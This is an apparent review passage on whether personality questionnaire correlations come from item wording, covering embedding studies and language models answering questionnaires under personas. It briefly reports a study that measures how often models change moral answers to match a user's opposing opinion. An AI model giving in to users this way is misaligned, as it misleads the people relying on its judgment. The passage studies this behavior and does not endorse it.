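Two studies from 2026 avoid direct training on people's answers. In *Evaluating Cross-Encoders for Semantic Similarity Assessment in Psychological Questionnaires*, Kainz, Labek and Viviani (2026) tested 12 cross-encoders, which process two items together and produce one similarity score, whereas embedding models process each item separately.

The answers came from 502 German speakers who completed two questionnaires, one measuring the Big Five and the other six kinds of personality problem. The researchers averaged the similarity scores and the strengths of the correlations for each of the 30 combinations of a Big Five trait and a problem, ignoring whether the correlations were positive or negative. A model could therefore do well if its scores showed that extraversion and social withdrawal are related, but not that they are opposites.

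Greater similarity was associated with stronger correlations for all 12 models, and the relationship was statistically significant for eight. With the German wording, similarity explained between 0.2% and 33% of the variation in the correlations. With the English wording, it explained 37% for the best model, although nobody had answered in English.

These percentages depend as much on the model as on the questionnaire. With the English items, one cross-encoder explained 0.9% of the variation, while an embedding model built from the same base explained 49%. The percentages therefore don't measure how much of people's answers wording accounts for. With only 30 combinations, the differences between models are also uncertain.

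Several of the cross-encoders were trained on human judgments of how similar two sentences are, so their scores should be close to those of a panel of judges. Some of the correlations they predicted probably reflect overlap in meaning. For example, neuroticism correlated most strongly with negative affect, and the two names describe much the same thing. But all the models were also trained on large collections of text, and the study cannot show how much their predictions relied on the meanings of sentences rather than information about people.

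In October 2026, Yanitski and Westbury (2026), in *semanticfa*, factor-analyzed a semantic matrix and compared the factors with those from 874,434 people's answers to the same 50 Big Five items. They used an embedding model that they had not trained on questionnaires. Across the 1,225 pairs of items, the matrix correlation between cosines and people's answers was 0.46, with a 95% interval from 0.34 to 0.58. That is about 21% of the variation. The factors matched to very different degrees:

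| Factor in people's answers | Congruence with the matching text factor |
|---|---|
| Openness | 0.92 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.84 |
| Neuroticism | 0.80 |
| Extraversion | 0.64 |
| Agreeableness | 0.52 |

In the factors from people's answers, every item loaded highest on the factor it was written for. The factors from the items' wording mixed Extraversion with Agreeableness. One of them combined items about sociability and warmth, such as "I feel comfortable around people" and "I make people feel at ease". Another combined ten items from four traits, including "I don't talk a lot" and "I am not interested in abstract ideas", that have little in common except their negative wording.

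People may distinguish sociability from warmth, despite the similar wording, because the two differ in real life. The model's trouble with opposites is a simpler explanation for part of the result. An item and a reverse-keyed item for the same trait had an average cosine of 0.58, while items for different traits averaged 0.57. Yet any English speaker knows that "I don't talk a lot" and "I am the life of the party" describe opposite people. A cross-encoder trained to detect contradictions came closer to people's answers, with a matrix correlation of 0.56, though Yanitski and Westbury did not test whether the improvement could be due to chance.

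Multiplying by −1 did not help. The matrix correlation fell from 0.43 to 0.14 when the researchers compared the cosines with answers they had reversed in the same way. This is the same problem as with "anxious" and "punctual", on a larger scale.

The five text factors are also weaker evidence than they appear. The researchers chose the largest of three versions of the embedding model because two of their main criteria agreed on five factors for that version. One of those criteria gave three factors for the smallest version and four for the middle one.

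The 0.46 may therefore understate the influence of meaning, because the model handles opposites badly, or overstate it, because the model has learned about people from text. The 50 items are also freely available, so its training text may include lists that group them by trait. In that case, the model would have learned some of psychologists' own conclusions.

### What similarity of wording cannot supply

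Some predictions clearly require more than overlap in meaning. In the United States, people's views on gun control and abortion tend to go together, although the two terms don't overlap in meaning. Ma and Powell (2025) note in *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?* that such links between dissimilar topics are often strong. They found that the language model GPT-4o could recreate the correlations among a varied set of attitudes. SurveyBot3000 was least accurate on attitudes, with a matrix correlation of 0.34, partly because attitude items generally correlate weakly, which leaves less to predict.

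The Jerusalem Post reports that ChatGPT predicted both the correlations and the average answers for two questionnaires before anyone had taken them. Similarity in meaning between items cannot predict the average answers. "I often lie" and "I often deceive people" are close in meaning, but that doesn't show how many people will admit to either. ChatGPT must have used some information about people to predict the averages, and it may have used the same information to predict the correlations.

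Schoenegger, Greenberg and colleagues (2025), in *AI can outperform humans in predicting correlations between personality items*, found that language models predicted these correlations better than most laypeople and most academic experts. Laypeople understand the items, so understanding them is evidently not enough to predict the correlations as accurately as the models do. But people may also be bad at turning a sense of similarity into a number, which would make their predictions worse even if the correlations depended only on meaning.

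Some correlations in people's answers have no counterpart in the wording. Yanitski and Westbury describe a study by Kojima and colleagues of 145 psychiatric symptoms, in which insomnia and physical symptoms formed one factor in people's answers but not in the text. The two probably occur together because of how the body works. Such cases count against the strong claim that the structure of answers comes entirely from language.

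When correlations predicted from wording match those in people's answers, the answers could still reflect either behavior or just the meanings of words. Feraco and Toffalini point out in *SEMbeddings* (2025) that similarities between words partly reflect the behaviors, thoughts and emotions the words describe. And if one act can count toward two traits, as Borkenau argued, even accurate ratings should follow the meanings of the words.

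These studies all compare a semantic matrix with people's answers, but none includes a behavior matrix. So they test only half of the systematic distortion hypothesis, which also predicts that ratings will fail to match behavior. Most of them also use self-descriptions, whereas Shweder and D'Andrade were mainly concerned with ratings of other people from memory. Researchers could now compute embeddings for the terms used in the old observational studies, such as the 11 verbs in D'Andrade's videotape study, and check whether the similarity between embeddings still predicts the ratings when coded behavior is held constant.

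## Language models as respondents, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, researchers have given many language models the same personality questionnaires that people fill in. If models that score high on "I am talkative" also tend to score high on "I am sociable", the correlation may reflect how the models behave, or just the similar meanings of the two words. Behavior is easier to record for models than for people, because most of what a model does is text that researchers can store and code.

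There is good reason to suspect the second explanation. People remember at least some of what they have done, but a model starting a new conversation usually has no record of earlier ones. Unless training gave it information about its own behavior, it is in much the same position as Passini and Norman's students, who rated people they had never spoken to.

### What counts as a respondent

A correlation requires several respondents, and with language models it is not obvious what a respondent is. Researchers have compared different models. They have also compared the answers of a single model under different persona prompts (instructions to answer as a described person), under different wordings of the instructions, or in repeated runs of the same prompt. Each choice produces a different rating matrix. Suppose two models rate themselves from 1 to 5, once as an outgoing person and once as a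 shy one (the numbers are invented):

| | Talkative | Quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, outgoing persona | 5 | 3 |
| Model A, shy persona | 3 | 5 |
| Model B, outgoing persona | 3 | 1 |
| Model B, shy persona | 1 | 3 |

The correlation between the two items depends on whether we compare personas, models or all four rows, and each result is correct. Across personas within each model, the correlation is −1, as the items' meanings would suggest. Across the models' averages (4 and 4 for model A, 2 and 2 for model B), it is 1, because model A gives higher numbers on both items. Across all four rows, it is 0.

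Repeated runs of one model are the least useful sample for correlating items. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, ran GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at three settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. Without personas, the answers to most items did not vary at all, so those items could not be correlated. Newer models may vary more, but if researchers ask each item in a separate conversation, chance differences on one item are unrelated to those on another. The expected correlation is then zero, whatever the items mean and however the model behaves.

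### Personas made of trait words

Persona prompts produce plenty of variation in the answers, but that variation can come directly from the meanings of the items. If the prompt describes someone as "extremely talkative" and the item is "I am talkative", the model only has to match the words.

The same can happen with less obvious matches. Suppose a researcher varies how "talkative" and how "organized" the personas are, independently of each other, and the model answers each item according to how close it is in meaning to these two words. Write $p_1$ and $p_2$ for the two levels, each with a variance of 1. The answer to "I start conversations" might be $0.8p_1$, and the answer to "I organize parties" might be $0.6p_1 + 0.6p_2$. The correlation between them is

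$$r = \frac{0.8 \times 0.6}{0.8 \times \sqrt{0.6^2 + 0.6^2}} \approx 0.71$$

This is the cosine between (0.8, 0) and (0.6, 0.6), which list each item's similarity to the two persona words. The rating matrix would therefore be a semantic matrix, even though it came from questionnaire answers.

Several studies build personas from a questionnaire's traits or answers and then test them with the same questionnaire. *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) describes personas built from adjectives that cover the 30 subtraits of a Big Five questionnaire, and uses that questionnaire to check whether the personas worked. In *The Personality Trap*, Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) gave five models 826 completed questionnaires, had them invent a person to fit each one, and then had them answer the same questionnaire in that person's role. The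 new answers largely matched the originals. This shows that the descriptions preserved the information in the questionnaire, but not that the invented people would behave accordingly.

### Orderly answers under persona prompts

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues mostly avoided this problem in the first experiment of *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023; journal version 2025). Their personas came from 50 short self-descriptions with little obvious connection to personality, such as "My favorite food is mushroom ravioli." They combined these with different instructions and answer formats to make 1,250 prompts, and gave 18 models two Big Five questionnaires and 11 related tests. They presented each item separately, so a model could not make its answers consistent by looking back at earlier ones.

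For some models and prompts, the answers met the usual standards for human questionnaires. Answers to items on the same scale correlated with each other. Extraversion scores on one questionnaire correlated with extraversion scores on the other, and clearly less with scores for other traits. The results were better for larger models and for instruction-tuned ones, which are further trained to follow requests.

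This is good evidence that the answers are not random, but similarity in meaning would predict the same results. The extraversion items on the two questionnaires are worded more like each other than like items about agreeableness. The 11 other tests were also questionnaires, chosen because their subjects are related to the Big Five. The ravioli description contains no trait words, but a model that infers from it how much someone values cooperation must be using beliefs about people, which may be an implicit personality theory learned from text.

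In a second experiment, Serapio-García and colleagues used 104 trait adjectives to set each trait at one of nine levels. The settings changed both the models' questionnaire scores and the social media posts they wrote. Posts are a kind of behavior, so the experiment goes beyond most questionnaire studies. But the adjectives were also in the prompt when the models wrote the posts, so the same words could have shaped the scores and the posts.

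To find out whether a model's answers contain anything beyond similarity, one can compare them with those of a program that uses nothing else. Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl (2026), in *LLMs as survey respondents*, did this with two surveys about vehicles. They gave three models some of a real person's answers and had them predict the rest. The simpler program turned every possible answer into a sentence, then picked the one whose embedding was closest to something the person had already answered. The table shows how closely the pattern of relations between items matched the human data, on a scale from 0 to 1, when only 20% of the answers were known:

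| Survey | Three language models | Two similarity programs |
|---|---|---|
| Automated vehicles | 0.91 to 0.94 | 0.71 and 0.74 |
| Light electric vehicles | 0.87 to 0.91 | 0.91 and 0.95 |

The models clearly used something besides similarity in the first survey, but they did no better than the simpler programs in the second. Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl point out that only the first survey's data are public, so the models may have seen that survey, or others like it, in training. Besides similarity, the models may have used knowledge of how people answer such surveys.

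### Agreeing with opposites

Sühr and colleagues found that language models often agreed with both "I am extraverted" and "I am introverted", which they would not do if they answered only by meaning. They gave 50 Big Five items to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. To measure the tendency to agree, they reversed the scores on reverse-keyed items and subtracted their average from the average of the other items. A respondent who answers by content scores about 0, and one who strongly agrees with everything scores 4. GPT-4 scored 0.6, higher than 89% of about a million people, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 both scored 1.5.

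They also had the models answer another Big Five questionnaire under 100 personas. None of the language models reproduced the five human factors, and only GPT-4 showed some separation between normal and reverse-keyed items. Yet Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of a scale's consistency, was 0.94 for Llama 2 and 0.92 for GPT-4 when all the items were in one conversation. The five-factor model fitted the same answers badly, with a fit index of 0.32 for Llama 2 and 0.58 for GPT-4, where 0.95 counts as acceptable. The index was only 0.71 for human answers to a similar questionnaire, so part of the poor fit is due to the five-factor model itself.

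These models are now old, but Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, found the same problem in 56 models, including several leading ones from spring 2026. They treated each model as one respondent and assumed that an answer depends on a trait, a response bias and noise. The trait raises the answers to normal items and lowers those to reverse-keyed items, while the bias moves both in the same direction. If $\rho$ is the correlation across respondents between their average answers to the two kinds of items, the share of the differences between respondents that comes from bias is

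$$\frac{1 + \rho}{2}$$

For neuroticism, $\rho$ was −0.82 among about 21,000 people and 0.68 among the models. Bias therefore accounted for 9% of the differences between people and 84% of the differences between models. The results for the other four traits were similar.

A questionnaire without reverse-keyed items cannot distinguish a consistent language model from one that habitually gives high numbers, because the habit also makes all the items correlate. Across 29 scales and tasks, Meyer and colleagues found that models appeared less consistent when more of the items were reverse-keyed (a correlation of −0.95, compared with −0.41 for people). The average correlation between their answers to different items was 0.61 on scales with almost no reverse-keyed items and near zero on balanced ones.

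So the correlations across models reflect something besides the meanings of the items, mostly response style. This need not contradict Serapio-García and colleagues, who compared prompts within each model. A bias that stays the same under every persona cannot produce a correlation across personas, as the invented table shows.

Five of the 56 models gave the same number to every item, which would not be expected even if they followed meaning only crudely, by topic. A model that responded only to topic, as many embedding programs do, might answer "calm" and "anxious" alike, but it should give different answers to items on different topics. The bias was smaller in the more capable commercial models, though still larger than in the average person.

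### One component in 45 questionnaires

In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 50 models questionnaires on a much wider range of subjects, including personality, anxiety, religion, values and well-being. They summarized each model's answers to each of 45 questionnaires as one score, then looked for dimensions shared by the scores. A single component explained 47.1% of the variance, and the next explained 12.0%. Questionnaires designed to measure very different things in people therefore largely separated the models along the same dimension.

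To interpret this line, they calculated how strongly a model's position on it correlated with its answers to each item. They then used embeddings of the 1,324 items to predict these correlations, which explained about 7% of the variation. Models near the high end of the line tended to give higher ratings to items about bodily symptoms and distress.

This 7% is not comparable to the matrix correlations in earlier studies because it concerns which items are associated with one component, not which pairs of items go together. Two near-synonyms could correlate strongly without affecting it much. The researchers also averaged the embeddings of single words and left out very common ones, which makes it hard to tell a statement from its denial. The figure is therefore weak evidence that meaning matters little.

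Human judges did better. Three psychology students rated 300 items on six properties, and their ratings together explained 22.1% of the variation for the 289 usable items. When all six properties were analyzed together, two made a clear difference. Models at the high end of the component agreed more with items about inner life, such as feelings and sensations, and less with items that make a person look good. Plisiecki and colleagues conclude that the component partly reflects how readily a model attributes experiences to itself.

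They found further support by telling the models to answer as a typical human, which reduced the variance between models by about 61%. The items on which disagreement shrank most included some about mental imagery, inner speech and empathy, as one would expect if the models had disagreed about whether such items applied to them. But items about persistence and how one dresses were also in this group.

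A habit of agreeing, which was not one of the six properties, could also explain part of the component. The items most strongly associated with the high end include "I am confused about how I feel" and "I consider the people I work with to be my friends", which seem to share little except that a model can agree with both. Seven of the ten items most strongly associated with the low end come from a single questionnaire, which usually uses 1 for "very true" and 4 for "very false". If the models saw that version and the researchers did not reverse the numbers, agreeing with these items would produce a low score. The apparent difference between the two ends would then come partly from the direction of the answer scale, which would also make the component harder to predict from meaning.

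One of the 45 questionnaires asked about the meaningless word "gavagai". Arias and colleagues studied human answers to this questionnaire in their 2020 article, *A valid and reliable measure of nothing*. Among the 45 models that answered all eight items, the first factor accounted for 27.9% of the variance, nearly the same as for a questionnaire about conspiracy theories (28.3%). Behavior could not have produced this pattern. It could come from grammar as well as from response style, because the sentences around the nonsense word still have a meaning.

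### Answers and behavior

Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, compared models' questionnaire answers with what the models were likely to write to users. They used 104 real requests for advice or conversation, each with five prepared replies. Earlier research had identified the values and traits each reply expressed by asking people to rate how closely it matched their own thinking. Song and colleagues calculated how likely each of eight models was to give each reply, then ranked the traits by the probability of the replies that expressed them.

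If questionnaires describe a model's behavior, trait rankings based on them should agree with rankings based on the model's replies. Two Big Five questionnaires of different lengths gave similar rankings, with an average correlation of 0.77. But the correlation with the reply-based rankings was only 0.26 for the longer questionnaire and 0.11 for the shorter one. For values such as kindness and power, the correlations were 0.74 between questionnaires and about 0.3 between questionnaires and replies.

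The questionnaire answers also grouped by trait much more closely than the probabilities of the replies did. Knowing which trait an item was meant to measure explained 49% of the variation in a model's answers to the longer Big Five questionnaire, compared with 9% expected by chance. Knowing which trait a reply expressed explained no more of the variation in its probability than chance. But this difference is partly due to the test material. When Song and colleagues used people's ratings of the replies instead, the values they expressed explained only about 8% of the variation, compared with 2% by chance.

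They suspected that the models recognized what each item was about from its wording. By comparing text with definitions of the traits and values, a sentence-embedding program matched 77% to 81% of the questionnaire items to the correct trait or value, but only 11% to 26% of the replies. To test this directly, they rewrote the items to make the trait less obvious. For example, "Is talkative" became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". For the Big Five, the share of variation explained by the trait fell from 49% to 24%, with a drop in all eight models. For values it fell from 53% to 43%, which could be due to chance.

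This experiment is the most direct evidence that wording produces some of the order in models' answers, because it changed the wording and kept the models the same. However, the rewritten item describes a narrower and more extreme act than "talkative" does, and people might also answer such items less consistently. Giving both versions to a group of people would show how much of the drop is specific to language models.

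The researchers also gave models demographic personas, such as an elderly or a left-wing person. The resulting changes in answers to the longer values questionnaire resembled the differences between such groups in real surveys (an average cosine of 0.60), but the changes in the probabilities of the replies did not (−0.03). The models evidently contained information about how these groups answer surveys, and it affected their output when the task looked like a survey.

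Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, compared language models' questionnaire scores with their behavior in tasks adapted from psychology experiments. In one task, the model decides how many cards to turn over when some carry penalties. In another, it answers a moral dilemma, then sees the question again with a user's opposing opinion, and the researchers record whether it changes its answer to match. Other tasks measured social bias, how well the model's confidence matched its accuracy, and whether it stayed equally confident when reviewing its answers.

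In 12 instruction-tuned models, only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% went in the direction that research on people predicts, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The largest models did somewhat better, but only one of them, at 82%, was clearly above chance.

This result is weaker evidence against the questionnaires than it seems. Within each model, the variation came from three standard prompts, three temperatures and three repeated runs. The analysis adjusted for prompt and temperature, which left mostly chance differences between runs. If a model happens to rate itself as slightly more extraverted in one run, there is no reason to expect it to turn over more cards in a separate conversation. This analysis could therefore miss a real link between traits and behavior across different models.

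Han and colleagues' persona experiment avoids this problem because the prompts changed the answers a lot. Models told to be agreeable rated themselves much more agreeable, but they gave in to users hardly more often. Likewise, models given personas with good self-control changed their answers about self-control but not the number of cards they turned over. Still, an agreeable person may be kind without giving up a moral opinion. Keepers' ratings of friendliness in apes failed to predict grooming for a similar reason.

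Molchanova, Mikhailova and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models to Simulate Personality*, told four models to act as someone high or low on a trait, then measured that same trait in their questionnaire answers and in short texts they wrote about topics such as their preferences. The questionnaire answers were highly consistent, with reliabilities above 0.85, but nearly half of the texts meant to express a level of neuroticism contained no detectable sign of it. The program that looked for these signs may have missed some, since it often disagreed with human judges about neuroticism. The texts expressed openness well. About 16% of the wording that revealed a trait came straight from the prompt, so even behavior can repeat the language of the assigned persona.

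### A test with all three matrices

None of these studies compared answers, behavior and meaning for the same pairs of items, and no other study seems to have done so yet. Song and colleagues came closest, but their questionnaires and replies contained different material, and they did not control for similarity in meaning.

Such a test would need items about acts that a language model can perform, such as "I ask users questions", "I apologize" and "I disagree with users". The response matrix, which is the rating matrix for models, would come from the models' answers to these items. The behavior matrix would come from counts of the same acts in conversations with users. The semantic matrix would need a method that recognizes opposites. In *Measuring How LLMs Internalize Human Psychological Concepts*, Hamada, Fujisawa and colleagues (2025) had GPT models score pairs of items from −1 for opposite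 meanings to 1 for identical ones. Human judges would be safer, because a language model might use the same beliefs about which traits go together when it scores the pairs as when it answers the questionnaire.

Suppose the test produced one of these two sets of results (all the numbers are invented):

| Matrix correlation | First result | Second result |
|---|---|---|
| Answers and meaning | 0.70 | 0.70 |
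| Behavior and meaning | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Answers and behavior | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Answers and behavior, holding meaning constant | 0.08 | 0.40 |

The last row is the partial correlation. For the first result, it is

$$\frac{0.40 - 0.70 \times 0.50}{\sqrt{(1 - 0.70^2)(1 - 0.50^2)}} \approx 0.08$$

A correlation of 0.40 between answers and behavior is only slightly higher than the 0.35 (0.70 × 0.50) expected if the two were related only through meaning. In the second result, the answers contain information about which acts go together that is not in the wording.

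Response style could spoil the comparison, so the questionnaire would also need reverse-keyed items and items about an invented trait, here "plimmish". The main explanations predict different correlations:

| Pair of items | Meaning alone | Habit of agreeing alone | Accurate reports of behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I ask users questions", "I seldom ask users anything" | Negative | Positive | Negative |
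| "I ask users questions", "I apologize" | Near zero | Positive | Same as in the conversations |
| "I am plimmish", "I am seldom plimmish" | Negative | Positive | No prediction |
| "I am plimmish", "I apologize" | Near zero | Positive | No prediction |

The second row matters most for the systematic distortion hypothesis, because the two acts have little overlap in meaning but might still occur together. Some clinical questionnaires include checks for careless answers, and *MindShift* (2025) reports that those in the MMPI identified models whose answers were too inconsistent to trust.

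Choosing respondents would be difficult. If researchers used personas described in trait words, those words could shape both the answers and the conversations, and the behavior matrix would also reflect the words' meanings. Using different models avoids this problem, but there are few of them, and models from one company are often closely related. Even with 50 independent models, the correlation between two unrelated items would fall between about −0.28 and 0.28 in 19 out of 20 samples. Researchers could instead train many versions of a single model on different examples of behavior, without using the trait words, and give each version the questionnaire.

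Researchers would also face the old dispute about coding. If another language model read each conversation and rated it on every trait, its ratings might reflect the same ideas about which words belong together. Counting question marks and apologies is cruder but less prone to this problem. For acts that require judgment, such as disagreeing politely, researchers could follow Romer and Revelle's proposal and give each category to a separate coder. With stored conversations, this would be fairly cheap.
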